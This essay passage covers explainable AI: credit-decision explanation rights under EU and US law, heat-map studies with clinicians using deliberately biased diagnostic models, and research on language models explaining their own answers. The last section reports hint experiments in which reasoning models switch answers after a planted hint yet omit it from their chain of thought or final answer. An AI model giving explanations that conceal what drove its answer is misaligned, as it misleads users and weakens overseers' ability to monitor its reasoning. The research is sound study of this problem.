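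Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including the article that defines them, until December 2027. An applicant therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. Once they can, they will not have to show that the decision was fully automated, which would avoid some of the disputes in the German courts. But the duty falls on the organisation that makes the decision. In a case like CK's, that would be the phone operator, which may know nothing about her except the score. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

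In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Applicants do not have to prove that a computer made the decision.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be faithful. If the lender uses a scoring system, its reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. A lender that scored the age of the applicant's car has to cite it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

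For the applicant with the unpaid bill, an American notice might list "age" and "payment record". (US law allows a statistically sound scoring system to consider age, as long as age does not count against people aged 62 or over.) She would then know that her age played a part, which she could not have learned from the counterfactual about the bill, but she would not know that paying the bill would be enough. The commentary allows lenders to find the principal reasons by comparing an applicant either with all applicants or with those who just passed, the same two comparisons as in the table. So even if two lenders used the same score, the factor that did her the most harm could be her age at one and her payment record at the other.

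### Should companies explain the mechanism or give reasons?

All these laws concern how a company reached its decision. Someone could reasonably object that CK needed a reason why the decision was right, which is the kind of explanation MYCIN could not give for its rules. A company that only has to describe its mechanism can comply in full while using a rule that nobody could defend. When a bank manager refuses a loan, the customer wants a reason she can argue with, not an account of what went on in the manager's brain. CK could not argue with "We multiplied your age mark by 0.6". If she were told that "People under 30 fail to pay their phone bills more often", she could ask for the figures, reply that she has left only one bill unpaid in nine years, or argue that it is wrong to judge her by other people of her age. A reason of this kind is also easy to understand, and the agency can give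 it without revealing its formula.

This is a good argument for requiring reasons, but not for leaving out the mechanism. Suppose the agency justified its refusal by saying that people with unpaid bills are a worse risk, which is sensible and probably true. If the formula gave the applicant's age three times the weight of her payment record, she could spend months disputing the bill and the agency would never have to defend that weighting. A bank manager can mislead a customer in this way too, but a court can inspect the agency's formula, so there is less excuse for relying on the agency's word.

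An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know which factors decided it before she can ask the company to justify them. The judgment in CK's case gives her a right to know those factors. It is much less clear whether the company must also justify the weight it gives to someone's age, because an explanation of the procedure actually applied can be true, concise and easy to understand without giving any reason why the procedure is fair.

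## Doctors shown heat maps by a biased diagnostic model

A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program can overrule it, whereas CK had to go to court over her credit score. An explanation is useful to the doctor if it makes the program's mistakes easier to notice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, researchers at the university published an experiment that tested this idea with models they had deliberately biased. The explanations were heat maps, which colour the areas of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model's output.

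### How software computes a heat map

The simplest kind is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). An image-recognition network takes in the brightness of every pixel and computes a score S for each possible answer, such as pneumonia. The map records how quickly S changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter and all the others stay the same:

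saliency of pixel i = | ∂S / ∂xᵢ |

Here xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ is the gradient (the rate of change), and the vertical bars remove any minus sign. To find the gradients, the software starts at the output and works backwards through the network, combining the rates of change at each layer. Developers use the same procedure in training to work out how to adjust the network's weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

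Suppose a model reads only two pixels, one in the lung with brightness *l* and one in the collarbone with brightness *b*, both between 0 and 1:

S = 1 + 2*l* − 3*b*

A higher score means that pneumonia is more likely. The gradients are 2 for the lung and −3 for the bone. The map shows only their sizes, so it correctly marks the bone more strongly, but a doctor can't tell that fainter bone raises the score. Bones tend to lose density with age, so this model is partly a crude age detector, and nothing on the map indicates that.

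The map also measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. If the model capped its lung term at 1, a lung pixel with a brightness of 0.8 would already reach the cap. Changing its brightness slightly would not change the score, so the gradient would be zero and the map would leave the lung blank, even though the score would be a full point lower without that bright patch.

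Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, and many medical studies use a variant called Grad-CAM instead. It works near the end of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some pattern. With Aₖ for the values in grid k, the calculation is

weight of grid k = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all its cells

map = positive part of (weight₁ × A₁ + weight₂ × A₂ + …)

Grad-CAM keeps only the positive values, which mark the regions that push the score up. The grids may have as few as 7 by 7 cells, and the software stretches the result over the whole X-ray, so the heat map looks blurred. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* attributes Grad-CAM's popularity to how easy it is to visualise, and warns that such tools can be unstable and can highlight regions that are not valid evidence of disease.

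### The Michigan experiment

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal JAMA, reports the experiment. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They worked through vignettes, short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each vignette, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

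1. Two vignettes came without AI and established each group's baseline.
2. Six came with a model's ratings for the three diseases. A standard model supplied three of these, and biased models supplied the other three.
3. A random 226 of the participants also saw a heat map with every rating. The remaining 231 saw only the ratings.
4. In one further vignette, as The Hospitalist reports, participants saw a consultation from a hypothetical colleague.

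One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. Researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Its heat maps highlighted features outside the lungs that change with age, such as bone density. Another model treated overweight people as likely to have heart failure, and its map highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

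Without AI, the participants got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval for that difference is −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the maps prevented more than half of the damage from the biased models, or that they added to it. Even with the maps, participants did clearly worse than they would have with no AI.

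The heat maps accurately showed what the biased models relied on. The pneumonia model did use the bones, so this failure differs from TikTok's, where the stated reason was false. Anyone who treats pneumonia knows that it is a lung disease, and the map clearly showed the model using the collarbone, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

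The experiment does not show where this went wrong. Participants may have ignored the map, taken it for a blurry picture of the lungs, or noticed the bones and still assumed that the rating had a sound basis. A sentence such as "The rating is high because the patient appears to be over 80" might have helped those who misread the map, and perhaps those who noticed the bones, but the researchers did not test one. Half of the AI ratings came from biased models, presumably a far larger share than in a working hospital.

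### Later trials on rejecting wrong advice

Doctors often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation, so an explanation has to overcome this habit to be useful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

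Heat maps have sometimes raised doctors' accuracy without helping them catch the AI's mistakes. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw the same AI scores, and a randomly chosen group also saw heat maps. Average accuracy, calculated by giving equal weight to images with and without lesions, was 83.8% with the maps and 79.1% without. The radiologists with maps did better mainly because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right (82.1% of the time against 72.4%). When it was wrong, they overruled it 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those without maps.

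The paper's accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so the gap between 57.7% and 50.8% may mean little. Still, it doesn't support the paper's suggestion that heat maps help experts overrule mistakes, though a parallel experiment does. Among 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected circuit boards, those with heat maps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, and those without overruled 86.4%. The difference between the two jobs is probably that a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing, while a faint shadow on a lung remains ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it.

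(Senoner and colleagues also suggest why an earlier study found a gain of only 1.5 points from heat maps, which matches the Michigan result for the standard model. Its participants had seen biased explanations too, and may have stopped trusting the good ones.)

Other studies of medical images have found small gains or none:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports on 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. The last step was not statistically significant.
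- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. The average gain was significant, but 20 of the 76 did worse.

Explanations in words have not done much better. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment (November 2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one. The odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), so a large benefit is unlikely.

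In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations, another kind of support. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before a language model answers. For each question, 46 physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

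The danger was that physicians who were right at first would switch to CORA's wrong answer. In these cases, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25, while those who thought at least one citation supported CORA kept it only 8 times out of 23. The gap is very large, but nobody assigned the physicians to see good or bad citations, so those who were already wavering may have been more inclined to find support. A citation is also a justification for the model's answer, not an account of how the model arrived at it, and Chanda and colleagues note that the answer may not reflect the sources at all.

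*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. On average, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with explanations would outperform someone without them in about 52.5% of random pairings, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. No type of explanation was reliably better than the others.

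The other review suggests that explanations might help if people also learn whether their answers were correct. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies to see whether people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. When participants got explanations but no feedback on their answers, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they got both, they did 0.3 standard deviations better, though the interval includes zero. This makes sense, because a doctor has to see a few highlighted collarbones followed by wrong diagnoses to learn that the highlight is a sign of error. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

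Some findings about wrong advice are more hopeful. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of explanations and performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two harm. It also mentions studies in which explanations of incorrect advice made clinicians trust the AI less. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that when both a lay reader of a radiology report and the AI were wrong, the AI's explanation could lead the reader to the right answer.

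*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recorded where people looked while they interpreted chest X-rays. When the AI was wrong, people given explanations they could check looked back and forth between the AI's output and the X-ray more often. They also correctly rejected more of its advice, but the paper presents that result only as context. More checking is a good sign, though a person can check an image carefully and still misread it.

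A trial that only counts correct answers while people are using the AI could also miss harm that appears afterwards. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which correct advice sometimes came with a wrong explanation. The participants picked up faulty reasoning from these explanations, and their understanding of the task was worse once they no longer had the AI.

Doctors' own opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations help them. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. Of these, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. Like the people at the photocopier, they may have been responding partly to the fact that a reason was given.

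### Does the map depend on the model?

A heat map could also fail in a more basic way, by having little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and then drawing the map again. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change.

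Scrambling the two-pixel model might change its weights from 2 and −3 to 1.5 and 0.2. The saliency map would then change from 2 and 3 to 1.5 and 0.2, making the lung the brighter point. A program that only traced outlines in the X-ray would draw the same picture as before.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of a large image classifier layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps at each stage using several similarity measures. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same even after the upper layers had become random. The guided backpropagation maps were sharp and convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, and the edges of a bird look like a good explanation for the answer "bird". The researchers also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and checked whether its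 maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The test can reveal a bad method, but a bad method can also pass if its map changes from one wrong picture to another. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also argue that some of the failures may be caused by the images used in the test rather than the methods.

The Michigan result is unlikely to be due to heat maps that depended too little on the model. In the examples the university published, the standard model's map covers part of a lung and the biased model's covers bones, so the maps did reflect what each model had learned.

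### What a heat map leaves the reader to guess

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, offer a better account of what went wrong. They start from psychological research on how people explain behaviour, and ask what an explanation must include if readers are not to invent the missing parts. Their example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed an unseen bump threw it off the road. A full account has four components:

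- what the system took the situation to be (a 50 km/h limit)
- what in the world caused it to do so (the sign, the camera and the debris)
- causes that affected the outcome without affecting the system's view of things (the bump)
- a contrast case, which shows what would have happened otherwise (with a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly)

Jacovi and colleagues call the first component the "internal representation". They mean something narrower than the weights and activations: what those numbers stand for in terms a person would use. Their completeness test is to go through an explanation and check which components it states. All the common methods they examined omit at least one. (They set aside causes like the bump, since these methods only try to explain the AI.)

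| Kind of explanation | What it supplies | What the reader has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, SHAP, LIME | The part of the input that mattered | What the system took that part to mean and, for text, what the alternative would be |
| Similar training examples | A case for comparison | Which shared feature mattered, and what the system took it to mean |
| Concepts, such as "whiskers" | Something the system recognised | What in the image caused this, and what the alternative would be |
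| Reasons written by a language model | Something the system supposedly recognised | The same as for concepts |

People fill these gaps with whatever would make sense if a person had made the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a model classifies a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is the concept "whiskers". Most people would assume that the model detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for them. If so, it will also detect whiskers in a picture of a rabbit on a lawn.

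The Michigan heat map highlighted the bones but did not show that the model was using them as a sign of old age. A clinician could assume that the map was slightly out of place, or that the model had found some sign of illness in the bones that humans overlook.

A biased model's heat map can do more harm when it highlights a plausible area than when it highlights bones, which at least look wrong. Suppose a model has learned to detect a collapsed lung by the drainage tube that staff insert to treat it. The tube runs into the chest, so the heat map covers the right area, and the doctor concludes that the model has detected the collapse itself. A patient whose lung has just collapsed has no tube yet, so the model may miss the collapse when its help matters most. Martens and colleagues describe the general danger that a doctor may follow flawed advice simply because its explanation doesn't conflict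 with what the doctor already believes.

Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it gives readers a picture of the system that its later behaviour does not contradict. They regard faithfulness as useful for this but not necessary. This standard seems too lenient for a doctor who sees only a few cases. A clinician who believed that the heat map was slightly out of place could see all three biased vignettes without finding a clear contradiction. An 82-year-old with perfectly clear lungs and a high rating might provide one. This is a reason to accept Jacovi and colleagues' other recommendation, that people should be able to change the inputs and see how the system responds.

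The completeness test is an argument supported by invented examples, and no trial has tested it. It fits the Michigan result well, but nobody has shown in a trial that adding the missing component would bring doctors' accuracy back up.

### Should hospitals validate models instead of explaining them?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued from the weaknesses of heat maps that explanations cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, meaning tests of how well a model performs on patients it has not seen before. Medicine has long treated drugs this way. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

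*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose many contributors also include Marzyeh Ghassemi, extends the argument to post-hoc explanations in general. It calls for qualified experts to verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its internals. It also argues that explaining a black box with a simpler model is paradoxical. A completely faithful explanation would show that the box had never been black, so the simpler model's explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

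An incomplete explanation can still be true and useful, like the spam filter's message about the word *prize*, so the paradox proves less than it seems to.

The comparison with aspirin also has a weakness, because aspirin keeps working when a hospital changes its routines, but a model may not. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. One of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. This predictor would have improved the model's results when it was validated on records from the same hospital. But at a hospital where priests visit everyone on Sundays, the model could wrongly predict which patients were dying.

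This example supports giving explanations to developers and auditors, who have time to examine thousands of cases and can test a suspicion with an experiment. It does not show that explanations help a doctor with one patient. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of cancer research, similarly argues that such maps may help to uncover shortcuts, but that a map does not validate a model by looking clinically plausible. Someone who suspects that a pneumonia model relies on age can confirm it by comparing the model's errors in older and younger patients. Validation would reveal this bias if someone thought to split the results by age.

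Validation measures how often a model is right across many patients, but a doctor needs to know whether it is right about a particular one. Even if the model is right nine times out of ten, this patient could be the exception. That is a good reason to want an explanation, but the trials have mostly failed to show that heat maps help doctors identify the wrong diagnoses. A heat map that makes correct diagnoses more convincing may also do the same for wrong ones.

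Besides validating the model, a hospital would have to test doctors using it, because what happens to the patient depends on what the doctor does with its advice. The test should include cases where the model is wrong and any heat map the doctors would see. Researchers rarely do this. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, two of which gave explanations to clinical users. None examined whether the users understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether the developers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong. None of the questions is about explanations.

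In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) objects to both sides. She argues that a model people can read is its own explanation, and therefore a faithful one, and that such models are often as accurate as black boxes. If the Michigan pneumonia model had been a scoring sheet with the line "aged 80 or over: 5 points", most doctors would have spotted the problem at once.

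A scoring sheet works well when the inputs are measurements such as age and blood pressure. On the X-rays, age was hidden in the brightness of the bones, and a scoring sheet would not include it unless someone had thought to add it. Rudin and others have therefore developed prototype models for images, which compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and base the diagnosis on the similarities. A doctor can view the matching parts side by side.

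These comparisons need testing as well. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such models in medical imaging, points out that a prototype can match a region of the image without driving the prediction. Researchers can test this by removing the prototype and seeing whether the prediction changes. The survey found only one study in which practising clinicians used the explanations. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's predictions, and finally with its prototypes too. The prototypes made them more confident but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model, and some did worse with the prototypes than without.

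## Language models explaining their own answers

A language model will answer "why?" in complete sentences, whereas a doctor can't ask a heat map why it highlights the collarbone. The model's own account of why it gave an answer is called a self-explanation. MYCIN also answered "why?" in English, but it did so by printing the rules it was running. A language model generates its explanation the way it generates all its text, one piece at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the answer.

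Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit because of a stain on the carpet, and mentions that her brother thinks so. The chatbot says yes, because a stain goes beyond normal wear and tear. The tenant wanted a second opinion, but if the chatbot would have said no without the remark about her brother, it has only repeated his opinion with a legal argument added, and she can't tell this from the explanation.

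Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on language models' explanations of their own answers, partly because they use different tests. Some researchers check whether an explanation helps to predict the model's other answers. Others add something intended to influence the answer, such as someone's opinion, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. If the tenant has understood the chatbot's reasons, for instance, she should be able to predict its answer about a scratched floor. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this in four steps:

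1. A language model receives a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. It gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, one that differs in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, the first answer and the new case. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
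4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), where A is the share of correct predictions:

NSG = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

The denominator of the NSG is the predictor's error rate without explanations, which is its room for improvement. If a predictor gets 14 of 20 cases right without explanations and 17 with them, the NSG is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, so the explanations removed half of the errors. A predictor that goes from 18 to 19 also scores 0.5. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means the predictor did better without them.

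The experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of cases about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors. Most of the new cases were real records. Earlier methods inserted random words or let a model rewrite the question, which could produce irrelevant changes or patients with medically inconsistent details.

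Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. Very weak models explained themselves badly, but above a modest size, larger models did not clearly do better.

A high NSG does not mean that a model is easy to predict. With explanations, predictors were most accurate on Gemini 3 Flash, at 82.4%, but its NSG was only 30.8% because they were already 74.6% accurate without them. Both the accuracy and the gain are therefore useful to someone choosing a model whose behaviour they need to anticipate.

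The NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for the diabetes cases and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men, although anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again.

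Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. These figures may slightly overstate the problem, since they can include cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. The misleading explanations did not seem to serve mainly to hide prejudice. In the income cases, they were no more common when the new case differed in race, sex or age, but more common when it differed in education. Perhaps the models had trouble describing how they used education, as people might.

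Some models also give different answers to the same question by chance, which no explanation could predict. The researchers estimated that, given this randomness, the best possible score was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 35%, so chance accounts for less than half of their shortfall from a perfect score.

### Could another model have written the explanation?

An explanation might help a predictor just by listing what any sensible reader would consider relevant. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

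| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The model's own explanation led to better predictions in every family, and all the differences are statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed on the new case, an employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

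Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the advantage of self-explanations could come from the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, but the Gemma models showed an advantage without producing any. Still, in every model family, explanations borrowed from another model gave predictors about nine-tenths of the benefit of self-explanations, so most of the benefit did not require privileged knowledge.

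Some of the gain also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they predicted far too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. The two strongest predictors made this mistake least, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

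All the predictors were language models, so the study does not show that reading the chatbot's explanation would help the tenant predict its next answer. People may start with different habits from the models, and trials have shown that doctors can easily draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate heat map.

### Planting a hint

The tenant wants to know whether a particular remark changed a particular answer. A hint test is closer to her problem than simulatability, which averages over many cases. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint has changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint.

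The explanation in these tests is usually the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Developers have trained many recent models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought, and some hope people could spot bad behaviour by reading this reasoning.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which gave models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

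*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models mentioned the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The average was 53.9% for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the kind closest to the tenant's situation.

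This range looks much better than the 2025 results, but it is hard to tell how much the models have improved. Young also reports that three methods of deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than by chance. A model may write "the professor suggests A, but let me check" and then choose A, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that acknowledges the hint's influence.

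Models that mention a hint in their reasoning also tend to leave it out of the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both the reasoning and the final answer for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where it had changed the answer.

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

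The hint appeared in the chain of thought in about 88% of cases and in the answer in about 33%. The search was for keywords, so the 88% includes cases where the model referred to the hint without acknowledging that it mattered. If the chatbot shows the tenant only its final answer, she probably won't see any mention of her brother's opinion.

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from Qwen 3 models (135 words on average) were more useful for predicting the models' behaviour than the same models' chains of thought (722 words on average). A summary of the important factors is easier to apply to a new case, but a chain of thought is more likely to contain a specific damaging detail that someone is looking for.

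Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will become less informative because stronger models are less likely to follow a planted hint. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report, that it had no workable test of this kind for reasoning faithfulness. The objection is fair for the strongest models, but hints changed the answer in about a quarter of Young's runs, so many models in use in early 2026 still followed them.

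### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

If the tenant's chatbot explains its answer by citing the law on wear and tear, its explanation may be true but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A neural network does many computations in parallel, and any explanation in ordinary sentences has to omit most of them. Zaman and Srivastava therefore think that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint can be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

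The usual hint test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought from three small models as unfaithful. The same chains of thought were then examined for signs that they had affected the answer.

Researchers replaced the model's chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on what it wrote. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of the cases where the reasoning was supposedly unfaithful, with a maximum of 60%. In a related test, they altered the model's weights so that it unlearned single steps of the reasoning. For one model, at least half of the cases they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

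Another experiment separates the influence a remark has through the chain of thought from the influence that bypasses it. In an invented example based on the tenant's question, the chatbot doesn't see the remark about her brother, reasons towards "no", and gives "yes" a probability of 10%. Adding the remark but keeping the old reasoning raises "yes" to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 percentage points. Leaving the remark out but pasting in the reasoning the chatbot wrote when it was there raises "yes" from 10% to 60%, so the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 50 points.

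Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterward. They also found traces of the hint inside the models. But when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting code, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the models took the answer from the code and then wrote reasons for it.

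They also generated 128 explanations per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. With 16 explanations and the professor's hint, it reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose with *k* for hints in the formatting code or hints that marked an option with black squares.

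They take the steep rise as a sign that the model's explanations were incomplete, and the flat lines as a sign of real unfaithfulness. The inference seems weak. If each explanation has a probability *p* of mentioning the hint, and the attempts are independent, then

faithful@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If *p*, the chance that a single explanation mentions the hint, is 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentions it. That chance falls below 2% when *p* is 0.1%. The same process can therefore produce a steep rise or almost none as the number of explanations grows, depending only on how rarely the model mentions that kind of hint.

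The software that checked whether an explanation mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. Compared with the researchers' own reading, it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers repeated the two tests that removed or unlearned reasoning, using only cases where no word from the hint appeared, and got the same results. They did not report doing this for faithful@k, where each extra explanation is another chance for a false mention.

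The experiment with moved reasoning is the best evidence for their position. It fits a chatbot that reached "yes" through an argument about wear and tear, but constructed that argument only because of the brother. The explanation is then true but incomplete, and whether it is sufficient depends on what the tenant wants from it.

The omission does little harm if she wants an argument she can check. She can look up whether a stain counts as wear and tear, and the law is the same whoever prompted the chatbot to bring it up. The omission also does little harm to a student who asks for a proof and can follow every step.

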